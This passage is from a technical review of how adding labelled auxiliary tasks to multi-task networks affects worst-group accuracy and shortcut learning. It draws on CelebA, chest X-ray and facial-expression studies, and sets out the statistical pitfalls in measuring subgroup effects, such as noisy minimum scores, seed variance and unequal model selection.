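CelebA has other labels that resemble each row of the table above. Predicting brown hair requires the encoder to represent hair colour, the target's core feature, though this label isn't entirely free of the gender shortcut, because men in these pictures are less likely than women to be blond. Predicting lipstick requires features that also indicate gender, so it could strengthen the shortcut. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examined seven attributes, including lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard, as possible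 shortcuts for blond hair, and found gaps between average and worst-group accuracy. But it used the attributes to define groups, not as added tasks, so the effect of training on them remains a prediction.

### Averages and gender gaps

Studies that train on many CelebA labels at once mostly report averages or gaps between groups. None of the results below comes from adding labels one at a time and tracking worst-group accuracy.

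*Multi-Task Learning for Visual Scene Understanding* (2022) reports an average accuracy of 91.91 per cent for a shared network and 91.52 per cent for single-task networks. An earlier experiment had found single-task networks more accurate, but that advantage disappeared once both kinds of network got enough tuning. *CRLoMTL* (Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of up to 3.50 per cent over single-task baselines on CelebA. Its method trains small task-specific corrections to a frozen network and merges them.

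As on Waterbirds, the smallest group barely affects averages like these. If accuracy on blond men fell by 40 points, the average over 40 attributes would fall by about 0.01 points.

*FairBranch* (Roy, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) comes closer by measuring how much performance differs between men and women on 17 CelebA tasks. One measure is the gap in how often the network recognises positive cases, and the other combines the gaps for positive and negative cases. The table shows the average change from single-task networks in percentage points, so a positive number in the last two columns means a wider gap. PCGrad and Recon reduce conflicts between the tasks' gradients, and TAG trains similar tasks together. FairBranch, the paper's own method, splits the network into branches and also corrects for unfairness.

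| Method | Accuracy | Gap, positive cases | Gap, both kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | +3.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Recon | +2.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| TAG | −1.2 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| FairBranch | +3.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

PCGrad improved accuracy but widened the gender gap. The changes in the gap are small, and the baseline may exaggerate them. Roy and colleagues took their set-up from *Learning to Teach Fairness-aware Deep Multi-task Learning* (2022), in which the single-task networks are trained to be fair. If they kept that baseline, part of the wider gap comes from dropping the fairness training, not from sharing a network. The comparison also lacks a plain shared network.

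Roy and colleagues examined individual tasks by counting how often the gradients of two tasks' losses pointed in opposing directions during training, for both accuracy and fairness. Their fairness loss takes, for each answer, the loss of whichever sex the network does worse on, so it is close to a worst-group loss. The label "attractive" had few conflicts with other tasks over accuracy but many over fairness. They conclude that it helps most other tasks' accuracy and hinders their fairness.

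The count is a useful warning about choosing tasks by their effect on the average, but it doesn't measure the marginal effect of adding a task, because it compares one task's fairness gradient with another's. A developer who adds "attractive" to the training set adds its ordinary loss, so the relevant comparison would be between that loss and the target's worst-group loss.

As with the census data, a gap can narrow because the better-off group does worse. In one comparison from *FairMT* (2025), two ordinary multi-task methods reached 87.7 and 84.8 per cent accuracy on CelebA, with gender gaps of 22.5 and 19.4 points on one measure. Two methods designed for fairness had smaller gaps, of 13.6 and 12.2 points, but their accuracy was 79.7 and 75.4 per cent.

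### People wearing hats

*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested the accuracy of gender classification on one subgroup of CelebA, people wearing hats. None of the gender-labelled training images showed people in hats, and only 1 per cent of the training images without hats had gender labels. Many more images, including some with hats, had labels for seven attributes such as makeup and beards.

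Xie and colleagues used these attributes in two ways. When the attributes are inputs, the network receives them together with the photograph, so its prediction can depend on them directly. When they are outputs, they serve as added tasks, and the network learns to predict them before it learns the target. The researchers made the same comparison on two sets of satellite data, using location, vegetation or climate data in place of the attributes and testing on regions left out of the labelled training data.

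| Accuracy on the unfamiliar group (%) | People with hats | Cropland, other US states | Land cover, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 72.6 | 90.3 | 58.3 |
| As inputs | 77.4 | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| As outputs | 77.7 | 91.6 | 61.0 |

Predicting the attributes raised accuracy on people with hats by 5 points, and on people without hats from 90.5 to 94.0 per cent. On the satellite data, training the network to predict the extra information helped, but giving it that information as an input hurt. Climate data that predict farmland or forest in one part of the world can mislead in another, and a network that receives them as inputs has no protection against this.

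The new labels came with extra photographs that the baseline never trained on, and some of those showed people wearing hats. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of such extra examples on the land-cover data, using a smaller but equal number each time. Accuracy in Africa was 57.7 per cent when the extra examples came only from the familiar regions, 59.3 when they came only from Africa and 59.8 with a mixture. They conclude that examples from the unfamiliar group are important for the gain. Adding labels to the same images provides no such examples, so a developer should not expect a 5-point gain from that alone.

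The paper also proves that this kind of pre-training cannot raise the expected error on unfamiliar data above the baseline's. The proof applies to a linear model in which the relation between the input and the target stays the same, so it does not cover cases where a shortcut stops working, such as X-rays that show a pneumothorax but no drain.

Xie and colleagues added up to fifteen CelebA attributes one at a time, but as inputs rather than outputs. Some additions raised accuracy on familiar images and lowered it on people with hats, even when all fifteen together improved both. Repeating the experiment with the attributes as outputs would test the effect of adding labelled tasks almost directly.

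### Age as the added label

Sometimes the added label is the suspected shortcut itself. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, used this design to find out whether a network's unequal performance comes from relying on a patient's age. Their main example is effusion, fluid around the lung, in a public collection of chest X-rays. The test has four steps:

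1. Train a shared network with one head for effusion and one for age. Multiply the gradient that the age head sends to the encoder by a factor s. A positive s makes the encoder represent age more strongly, a negative s makes it represent age less, and s = 0 gives the single-task baseline.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a new linear head to predict age from its features. The average error, in years, measures how much information about age the features contain.
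3. Measure how the network's error rates for effusion change with age.
4. Repeat this for 25 values of s and five random seeds, and check whether networks with more information about age are also less fair.

For the third step, Brown and colleagues fit two curves relating the network's answer to age, one for patients with effusion and one for patients without. Separation is the average steepness of the two curves, and zero means no steady change with age. They translate a separation of 0.02 into a 22 per cent change in performance per decade of life, but it is the odds that change by 22 per cent, so the detection rate can change by much less. A network that finds 80 per cent of effusions at one age would find about 83 per cent in patients ten years older, or 77 per cent if the curve slopes the other way.

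Patients with effusion were on average only 3 years older than those without, so Brown and colleagues also dropped some patients to create a biased version of the data with a larger age difference and a balanced version with almost none. In the table, AUC measures overall performance, and a negative correlation means networks with less information about age were fairer.

| Data | Age difference (years) | AUC | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness | p-value |
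|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 0.882 | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 | 0.901 | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.883 | +0.12 | 0.22 |

The test clearly detects the shortcut in the biased data. Reducing the information about age roughly halved the separation in that data and slightly lowered overall performance. On the original data, it improved fairness only slightly and also lowered overall performance.

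Only the runs with positive s correspond to adding a labelled task. On the original data, performance on effusion did not change noticeably when the encoder was made to represent age more strongly than the baseline. The published correlations combine runs with positive and negative s, so they do not isolate how adding age as an ordinary task affects fairness.

Brown and colleagues did not use worst-group accuracy for the test, and they advise against it, because a change in overall performance could dominate the result. This makes sense for detecting a shortcut, but it means we can't tell from the results whether the worst-off patients got better diagnoses. When fairness improved and overall performance fell, accuracy for those patients could have risen or fallen.

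The results differed for other conditions. When networks were tested on detecting an enlarged heart, with race (Black or White) in place of age, those with more information about race were less fair (correlation 0.47), and some fairer networks performed as well as the baseline. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than those without it, and a skin-disease network was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. However, changing the amount of information the network had about age did not consistently change the unfairness.

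The acne correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), nearly as large as the −0.22 (p = 0.016) in the original effusion data, but Brown and colleagues count only the effusion result as evidence of a shortcut. With 125 runs, a correlation of −0.18 would have just passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Because researchers can always train more networks, the size of the correlation is a better guide than whether it passes.

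### Predicting an attribute and removing it

Adding an age head and removing age from the features require the same labels, and the code differs by little more than a minus sign. For the encoder, each training step is proportional to

−(∇L(effusion) + s ∇L(age))

When s is positive, the step lowers the age head's loss, so the features describe age better. A negative s makes the step raise that loss, so the encoder learns to make age difficult to predict while the age head keeps learning to predict it from whatever information about age is left in the features.

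Adding the label in the ordinary way therefore makes the attribute easier for the effusion head to use, rather than training the network to ignore it. The effusion loss does not penalize this use, so preventing it requires an additional penalty, as in *MIMM-X*.

Representing an attribute is also different from relying on it. Among networks that could predict age to within about 9 years, those trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, while those trained on biased data had 0.0384. The features described age equally well, but only the biased data made age a useful shortcut. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) also uses multi-task learning to study race and sex in X-ray networks, and likewise separates whether a network encodes such information from whether it uses it.

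Networks trained without demographic labels usually learn some demographic information anyway, so adding an age label strengthens something the encoder has already partly learned. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks trained only to recognise disease contain significant information about age, race and sex, across X-rays, eye scans and skin images. In Brown and colleagues' effusion baseline, the linear head's average error in predicting age was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained on age directly.

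Removing information about age can discard evidence that a doctor would rightly use, because age affects the risk of many diseases. Removal may also be incomplete, as *ShortKit-ML* cites analyses in which directions linked to bias remained in the features after an attempt to remove them.

A developer who has age labels can often balance the data by age, which is simpler than adding a second head. Balancing barely changed the AUC for effusion (0.883 against 0.882) and made the networks fairer.

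### Rare facial expressions

Extra labels can also fail because the network can predict them without learning the distinction it needs to classify the worst group correctly. Nguyen, Van and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Latent for Partially-Labeled Multi-Task Facial Affect Recognition*, trained networks on 142,382 video frames of faces with up to three kinds of label: one of eight expressions, the movements of twelve facial muscle groups, and two numbers for how pleasant and how intense the emotion is. All three are available for 37 per cent of the frames. The groups are the eight expressions, and the measure is the F1 score.

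The researchers tried showing rare expressions more often, putting more weight on difficult examples, requiring a wider margin for rare classes, and correcting the outputs for class frequency, but anger and fear stayed near the bottom with every loss. Training the encoder first on AffectNet, a separate collection of labelled faces, raised the F1 score for anger from 0.11 to 0.23 but did not improve the score for fear.

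Huynh, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *The Circumplex Degeneracy Behind the Rare-Class Limit in Affect Recognition*, offer an explanation. They averaged the pleasantness and intensity of each expression and measured the distances between these averages. Anger and happiness were 1.142 apart, but anger and fear were only 0.054 apart. Because anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, a network can predict pleasantness and intensity well without distinguishing angry faces from frightened ones, so adding that task doesn't train the encoder to distinguish them.

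The shared network still failed on anger and fear after training on the muscle labels, although these labels should work better because the two expressions use different muscles. Huynh and colleagues also tried a loss that used muscle movements to penalise confusing anger with fear more heavily, but the network still failed on anger. They conclude that the problem lies in the features, not in how rare the classes are.

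The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Repeating frames adds no new angry people to learn from, and the training frames come from just 257 videos. Adding new faces from AffectNet more than doubled the score for anger, so a shortage of varied examples may be part of the cause.

It is also unclear whether the added labels helped expression recognition overall. Nguyen and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.394 for a standard joint model and 0.403 for a model dedicated to expressions. But the dedicated model uses features from an encoder that had already been trained on all three tasks, so it is not a single-task baseline.

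Nguyen and colleagues' own method, which passes the features for all three tasks through a narrow shared layer of 96 numbers, scored 0.446. In a smaller test on AffectNet, the narrow layer sometimes helped even when no labels were missing, and they attribute the gain partly to the layer's narrowness. Testing an expression-only network with the same layer would separate that effect from the effect of the added labels. All these scores come from the validation videos that the researchers used to choose their settings, so they are probably somewhat too high.

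One experiment adds a single kind of label at a time. Training the muscle-movement model on pleasantness and intensity as well changed its average F1 score from 0.539 to 0.534. The difference is about the size of the variation between runs, and the paper does not break it down by muscle. A breakdown would have been most informative for the rarest movements, which scored only about 0.2 in a related model.

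## How to measure the effect of an added task on the worst group

Many of the effects in these experiments are only 1 to 3 points, and they are often measured on groups with a few hundred test examples or fewer. Chance alone can produce effects of that size, and so can small differences in how researchers train and choose the networks they compare.

### The lowest of several noisy scores

Suppose a network has a true accuracy of 80 per cent in each of four groups, and the test set has 100 examples from each. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so one group might score 84 and another 77 by chance. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four scores. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest is on average 1.03 standard errors below their common mean, so measured worst-group accuracy averages about 76 per cent even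 though every group's true accuracy is 80.

The bias grows as groups get smaller or more numerous:

| Groups | Test examples in each | Standard error (points) | Average lowest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 2 | 78 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 76 |
| 4 | 25 | 8 | 72 |
| 16 | 100 | 4 | 73 |

Large datasets can also have small groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the smallest group in CheXpert, a standard dataset of chest X-rays, makes up 0.3 per cent of the training images. If the group has the same share of the 33,419 test images, it contains only about 100 of them.

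Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same problem in measures of the gap between groups, such as the highest accuracy minus the lowest. They show that these measures overstate the true gap, especially when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, they derive the size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

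With four equally good groups of 100, the true variance is zero but the measured variance averages 16, which looks like a typical spread of 4 points. Subtracting 16 corrects it. Confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which recomputes a measure on many random resamples of the test data, need a further correction because the resampling adds its own noise. When Lum and colleagues corrected for this noise on a dataset of incomes, the gaps between groups no longer looked statistically significant. They don't analyse the lowest measured accuracy by itself, but it is too low for the same reason that the gap is too high.

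The bias is larger when the groups' true accuracies are closer together, so it may not cancel when networks with and without the added task are compared. If the single-task network's true accuracies are 70, 90, 90 and 90 per cent, the weakest group almost always scores lowest, and the measured minimum averages about 70. If an added task brings all four groups to 80, the measured minimum averages 76, so the true gain of 10 points looks like about 6.

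A change in noise can also look like a change in robustness. Suppose that each group's accuracy varies independently between training runs, with a mean of 80 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points, and that an added task only reduces this standard deviation to 2 points. With the test noise included, average worst-group accuracy rises from 73.4 to 75.4 per cent, although every group still averages 80. The added task has not made any group easier to classify, though steadier training does make a developer who deploys a single network less likely to get a bad one.

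Averaging each group's accuracy over the runs before taking the minimum would remove most of this effect. To deal with noise in the test set, a researcher can find the worst group on validation data and then measure its accuracy on the test data. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen group's accuracy, though another group may be slightly worse.

Testing both networks on the same examples also makes the estimated difference in accuracy more precise, because only the examples on which they disagree affect it. If two equally accurate networks disagree on 10 of the 100 examples in a group, the difference has a standard error of 3.2 points. With a separate test set for each network, the standard error would be 5.7 points.

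### Variation between training runs

On Waterbirds without group labels, Kulkarni and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 80.1 per cent for the single-task network and 83.3 per cent with reconstruction and the L1 penalty. The standard deviations over five seeds are 4.6 and 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(4.6²/5 + 3.4²/5) ≈ 2.6

The gain of 3.2 points is about 1.25 standard errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −3 to +9 points. Two equally good methods would differ by 3.2 points or more in about a quarter of such experiments. Adding reconstruction to the penalty gains 1.3 points over the penalty alone, with a standard error of 2.9.

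Other results from the same study make it more likely that the full method really helps. When group labels were used to choose the model, the method gained 2.1 points on Waterbirds (standard error 1.4) and 2.0 on the small set of comments (standard error 1.2). The average gain across the two datasets is about 2 points, with a standard error of 0.9. This is reasonable evidence of a small improvement, though no single comparison would have been enough.

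Pairing the seeds could make such comparisons more precise. Each pair of runs would use the same starting weights for the encoder and the target head, and the same order of target examples, with the added task as the only planned difference. If a seed raises or lowers accuracy in both networks, subtracting one result from the other cancels the shared effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired results, the standard error of the Waterbirds comparison would fall from 2.6 to 1.8 points. But the added task changes every step of training, so the two runs may soon diverge, and the correlation could be close to zero. A researcher can check whether pairing helps by computing the standard deviation of the paired differences.

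More runs help in any case. With the standard deviations above and no pairing, an experiment needs about 25 runs of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 3.2 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 64 runs of each kind. That many runs is practical for a small dataset like Waterbirds, but not for a large language model. Extra runs do not reduce the noise from a small test group.

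### Choosing which network to report

Researchers try several settings and can stop training at different points, so they have many candidate networks to choose from. How they choose can affect worst-group accuracy more than the added task does. Kulkarni and colleagues estimate that choosing with group labels, instead of by average accuracy, adds about 5 to 15 points, while the added task and its penalty add about 2.

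A researcher therefore needs to choose both networks in a comparison by the same rule. If a researcher chose the single-task network for comments by average accuracy and the joint network by worst-group accuracy, the scores would be 51.6 and 69.4 per cent, and nearly all of that 17.8-point difference would come from the change of rule. Using group labels to choose the single-task network also lowered its average accuracy, by 1.4 points on Waterbirds and 2.5 points on the comments.

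Developers without group labels can use worst-class accuracy, which is a better option than average accuracy for choosing a network. It is the lowest accuracy on any class, such as blond or non-blond people, so it needs only the target labels. Balanced accuracy instead averages the accuracies of the classes. Yang and colleagues compared several selection rules on six datasets by how much worst-group accuracy each one lost relative to an ideal rule that always picks the best available network.

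| Points of worst-group accuracy lost | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing by worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Choosing by balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Choosing by AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Choosing by overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy works well when the network performs poorly on the whole class that contains the worst group. It is less useful when accuracy differs greatly between two groups in the same class, because high accuracy on one can hide low accuracy on the other.

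The amount of tuning has to be equal as well. Kulkarni and colleagues list eight combinations of learning rate and batch size for Waterbirds, and the joint method has nine further combinations of task weight and penalty strength. Searching all of them would mean 72 settings for the joint network and 8 for the single-task one. Suppose that all the settings are equally good and that each five-run average has a standard error of 1.2 points. The best of 8 will look about 1.7 points better than it is, and the best of 72 about 2.9 points better. The joint network would then appear to gain 1.2 points from the longer search alone. (This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that a setting which is lucky on the validation data is equally lucky on the test data.)

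Yang and colleagues' procedure avoids most of this. They try 16 randomly chosen settings for each method and select the best on validation data. They then retrain with that setting using three different seeds and report only the new runs, so the reported score does not include the luck that helped the setting get selected. Three seeds are too few to detect small effects, but the procedure also works with more.

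### Comparison runs

Even a precise measurement leaves open why the added task made a difference. If the task brings its own dataset, the joint network has more images, more labels and more computation than the single-task baseline. At least four kinds of training run are necessary to separate these:

| Training run | Extra images | Added labels | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | No | None | No |
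| Target alone, trained for longer | No | None | Yes |
| Target and shuffled task | Yes | Shuffled | Yes |
| Target and real task | Yes | Correct | Yes |

Comparing a network trained on the target and the real added task with one trained on the target alone gives the total effect, which is what a developer usually cares about. The longer single-task run rules out extra training as the explanation. The joint network should also train on the target examples as often as the baseline does, and the target's weight in the loss should stay fixed as tasks are added. Otherwise, an apparent effect of the added task may come from reduced training on the target.

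The run with shuffled labels uses the same images and the same number of labels of each kind, but assigns the labels to images at random. If the shuffled labels help the worst group as much as the real task does, the benefit does not come from the meaning of the labels. However, random labels may also do harm, because the network can fit them only by memorising images, which takes up capacity. A real task that beats the shuffled run but not the single-task baseline has therefore not helped the worst group.

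When both tasks label the same images, the added task's labels can be shuffled in two ways. On Waterbirds, for example, the added task might be "is there water behind the bird?" Shuffling its labels over the whole training set destroys both their correlation with bird type and their link to the images. Shuffling them separately among waterbirds and landbirds keeps the correlation, since most waterbirds still have the label "water", but the labels no longer indicate which waterbirds have land behind them. If the real task lowers worst-group accuracy and the task shuffled within each bird type does not, the harm comes from learning to recognize the background and not from the correlation between the labels alone.

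With several candidate tasks, the researcher should add them in several random orders and train each set from scratch. If a task always joins last, its own effect is impossible to separate from the effect of joining a crowded network. Ten candidates form 1,024 sets, but ten random orders involve at most 92 of them, including the single-task baseline. Averaging a task's marginal effect over the orders estimates its typical contribution, which game theorists call its Shapley value. Averaging the results for all sets of the same size shows how worst-group accuracy changes with the number of tasks, whichever tasks they are. (The linear scores for the census data do something similar for overall performance.)

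It is also important to measure the overlap between tasks before training them together. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that the helpful tasks were the related ones. For the correlation between a label and an attribute, Yang and colleagues use normalised mutual information:

2 I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y))

H is the uncertainty in each variable, and I is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty in the other. The same measure works for the labels of two tasks. It is 0 when the labels are independent and 1 when they determine each other. Small values can be misleading. For two balanced yes-or-no labels that agree 70 per cent of the time, the measure is only 0.12, but in the earlier worked example that much agreement lowered the worst group's accuracy by 12 points. At 90 per cent agreement, the measure is 0.53 and accuracy fell by 38 points.

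Yang and colleagues point out that this number does not measure how easily a network can recognise the attribute in the input. A researcher can test that by training a linear head on the frozen single-task encoder to predict the attribute, as Brown and colleagues did for age. If the head already predicts it well, the encoder has less to learn from the added task.

### Groups that the added task creates

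A new task can introduce a new shortcut that the original groups may not reveal. Suppose a developer adds lipstick detection to a network that predicts blond hair, and the network starts using lipstick as a cue for blond hair. Groups based on hair colour and gender would combine blond women with and without lipstick, so their average accuracy could hide a loss among those without it. The evaluation therefore also needs groups that combine the target label with each added label, where the test set is large enough.

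Gourabathina and colleagues prove a related result about group DRO. In any division of the data into two or more groups, at least one group can be left out so that either ordinary training is already among the best solutions for the remaining groups, or some solution that is best for those groups does worse than ordinary training on the omitted one. They recommend a test in which researchers choose the model using only some of the groups and then report the worst accuracy over all groups. The same test would suit added tasks, because a developer rarely knows every shortcut in advance.

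A test set where the two tasks' labels are less correlated than in training, or correlated in the opposite direction, would reveal gains that depend on the training correlation. Reporting accuracy for every combination of labels does almost the same, because readers can then weight the groups to match any new correlation. It also shows whether a different group has become the worst, which reporting only the lowest accuracy does not.

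However, accuracy within groups does not show how often a network is correct when it predicts a given class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. One network detects 60 of the 100 cases and raises 20 false alarms, so the lower of its two class accuracies is 60 per cent, and 75 per cent of its disease predictions are correct. Another detects 80 cases and raises 120 false alarms. Its lower class accuracy is 80 per cent, but only 40 per cent of its disease predictions are correct. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off in experiments, where networks with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the share of correct predictions for the class where that share is lowest. An added task that makes the network predict the rare class more often could therefore look like an improvement if worst-group accuracy were the only measure.

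### The worst group and the worst task

Several studies of multi-task learning report "worst-case" results for the task with the lowest accuracy, not the worst group within a task. Worst-task and worst-group accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network classifies birds with 97 per cent accuracy on average and 73 per cent in the worst group, and recognises scenery with 90 per cent accuracy. If giving scenery more weight raises its accuracy to 94 per cent but lowers bird accuracy to 96 per cent on average and 65 per cent in the worst group, worst-task accuracy rises by 4 points while worst-group accuracy falls by 8.

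*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses performance on the worst task as its main measure for language models trained to solve puzzles. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the average for that question. If all the answers score the same, the question has no effect on training. This happens more often in some tasks than in others, so a task's actual influence can be well below its intended weight. The multi-task version, MT-GRPO, puts more weight on tasks with low scores or slow progress, and draws extra questions from tasks where many questions have no effect.

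In the MT-GRPO paper's largest comparison, which used easy, medium and hard versions of three kinds of puzzle, the method raised worst-task accuracy to 46.3 per cent, 16 points above standard GRPO and 6 above DAPO, a stronger baseline. Each of the nine tests has 200 questions, so a score near 46 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. This makes the lead over DAPO less certain than the lead over GRPO, although a 12.6-point gain over DAPO with a larger model and different tasks supports it. None of these results measures subgroups within a task or the effect of adding a task, since they come from reweighting a fixed set of whole tasks.

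An earlier method, Lookahead-DRO, is closer to a tool for studying added tasks. *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (Michel, Ruder and Yogatama, 2021) uses the gradient product introduced earlier to estimate each task's loss after one training step on any of the tasks. The method then looks for the mixture of tasks that minimizes the highest task loss after that step, instead of training on whichever task is currently worst. Applied to the losses of groups within the target task, the same calculation would estimate which added tasks help or harm the worst group at that point in training.

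An experiment comparing ordinary DRO with Lookahead-DRO on about 40 languages, each treated as a task, shows why a single-task baseline matters. Ordinary DRO had the best perplexity (lower is better) on the worst language, at 35.1 against 55.5 for Lookahead-DRO. But some languages are harder to predict than others whatever the method. When each language was compared with a separate model trained for it, Lookahead-DRO did better, with a largest increase in perplexity of 192 per cent against 287 per cent for DRO. Likewise, a group can have the lowest accuracy because its examples are ambiguous, even if the added task has not harmed it. Comparing each group with its own single-task result shows whether the added task lowered its accuracy.

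Michel and colleagues also divided the CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 tasks. For each method, they plotted the best combinations of average and worst-task accuracy its networks achieved on the test set. Lookahead-DRO had nine settings to try, DRO had five, and the two other methods had no extra settings, so Lookahead-DRO had more chances of a lucky result. The researchers report that the pattern of results held with different seeds, but the differences between methods shrank as the network grew. A test of added tasks should therefore use more than one network size.

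### Benchmarks for subgroups

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SubpopBench, has much of what such a test needs. It compares 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using more than 10,000 trained networks. It distinguishes four problems that can occur together: spurious correlations, rare attributes, rare classes, and attributes absent from training. But it does not vary the number of tasks, since each dataset has one target and none of the 20 methods adds another labelled task.

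Yang and colleagues tested changes to the encoder's training and the final layer's training separately, balancing the groups or classes in each. Their results suggest where added tasks might be most useful. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training.

| Change in worst-group accuracy (points) | Balanced encoder training | Balanced final layer |
|---|---|---|
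| Spurious correlations | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare attributes | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rare classes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attributes absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Changing the encoder helped only with rare attributes. An added task acts mainly through the encoder, so it may have more room to help on datasets with rare attributes, such as MultiNLI and the X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR, than on Waterbirds. However, an added task can give the encoder new information, while balancing only changes how often it trains on existing examples.

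*BREEDS*, by Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), uses the class structure of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to test networks on subgroups that were absent from training. SubpopBench includes one of its datasets. The 2026 comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues does not include a method that adds a second labelled task either.

CelebA could fill this gap without new annotation. SubpopBench uses only its labels for hair colour and gender, so researchers could add the other labels as tasks while keeping the images and the original test groups the same. The main obstacle is the size of the smallest group. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in the training set, the test set contains only about 170 of them. At the 57.6 per cent worst-group accuracy that Yang and colleagues report for ordinary training, the standard error for a group of that size is nearly 4 points. Pairing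 the comparisons would reduce the uncertainty, but reliably measuring an effect of 1 or 2 points would probably require more photographs of blond men.
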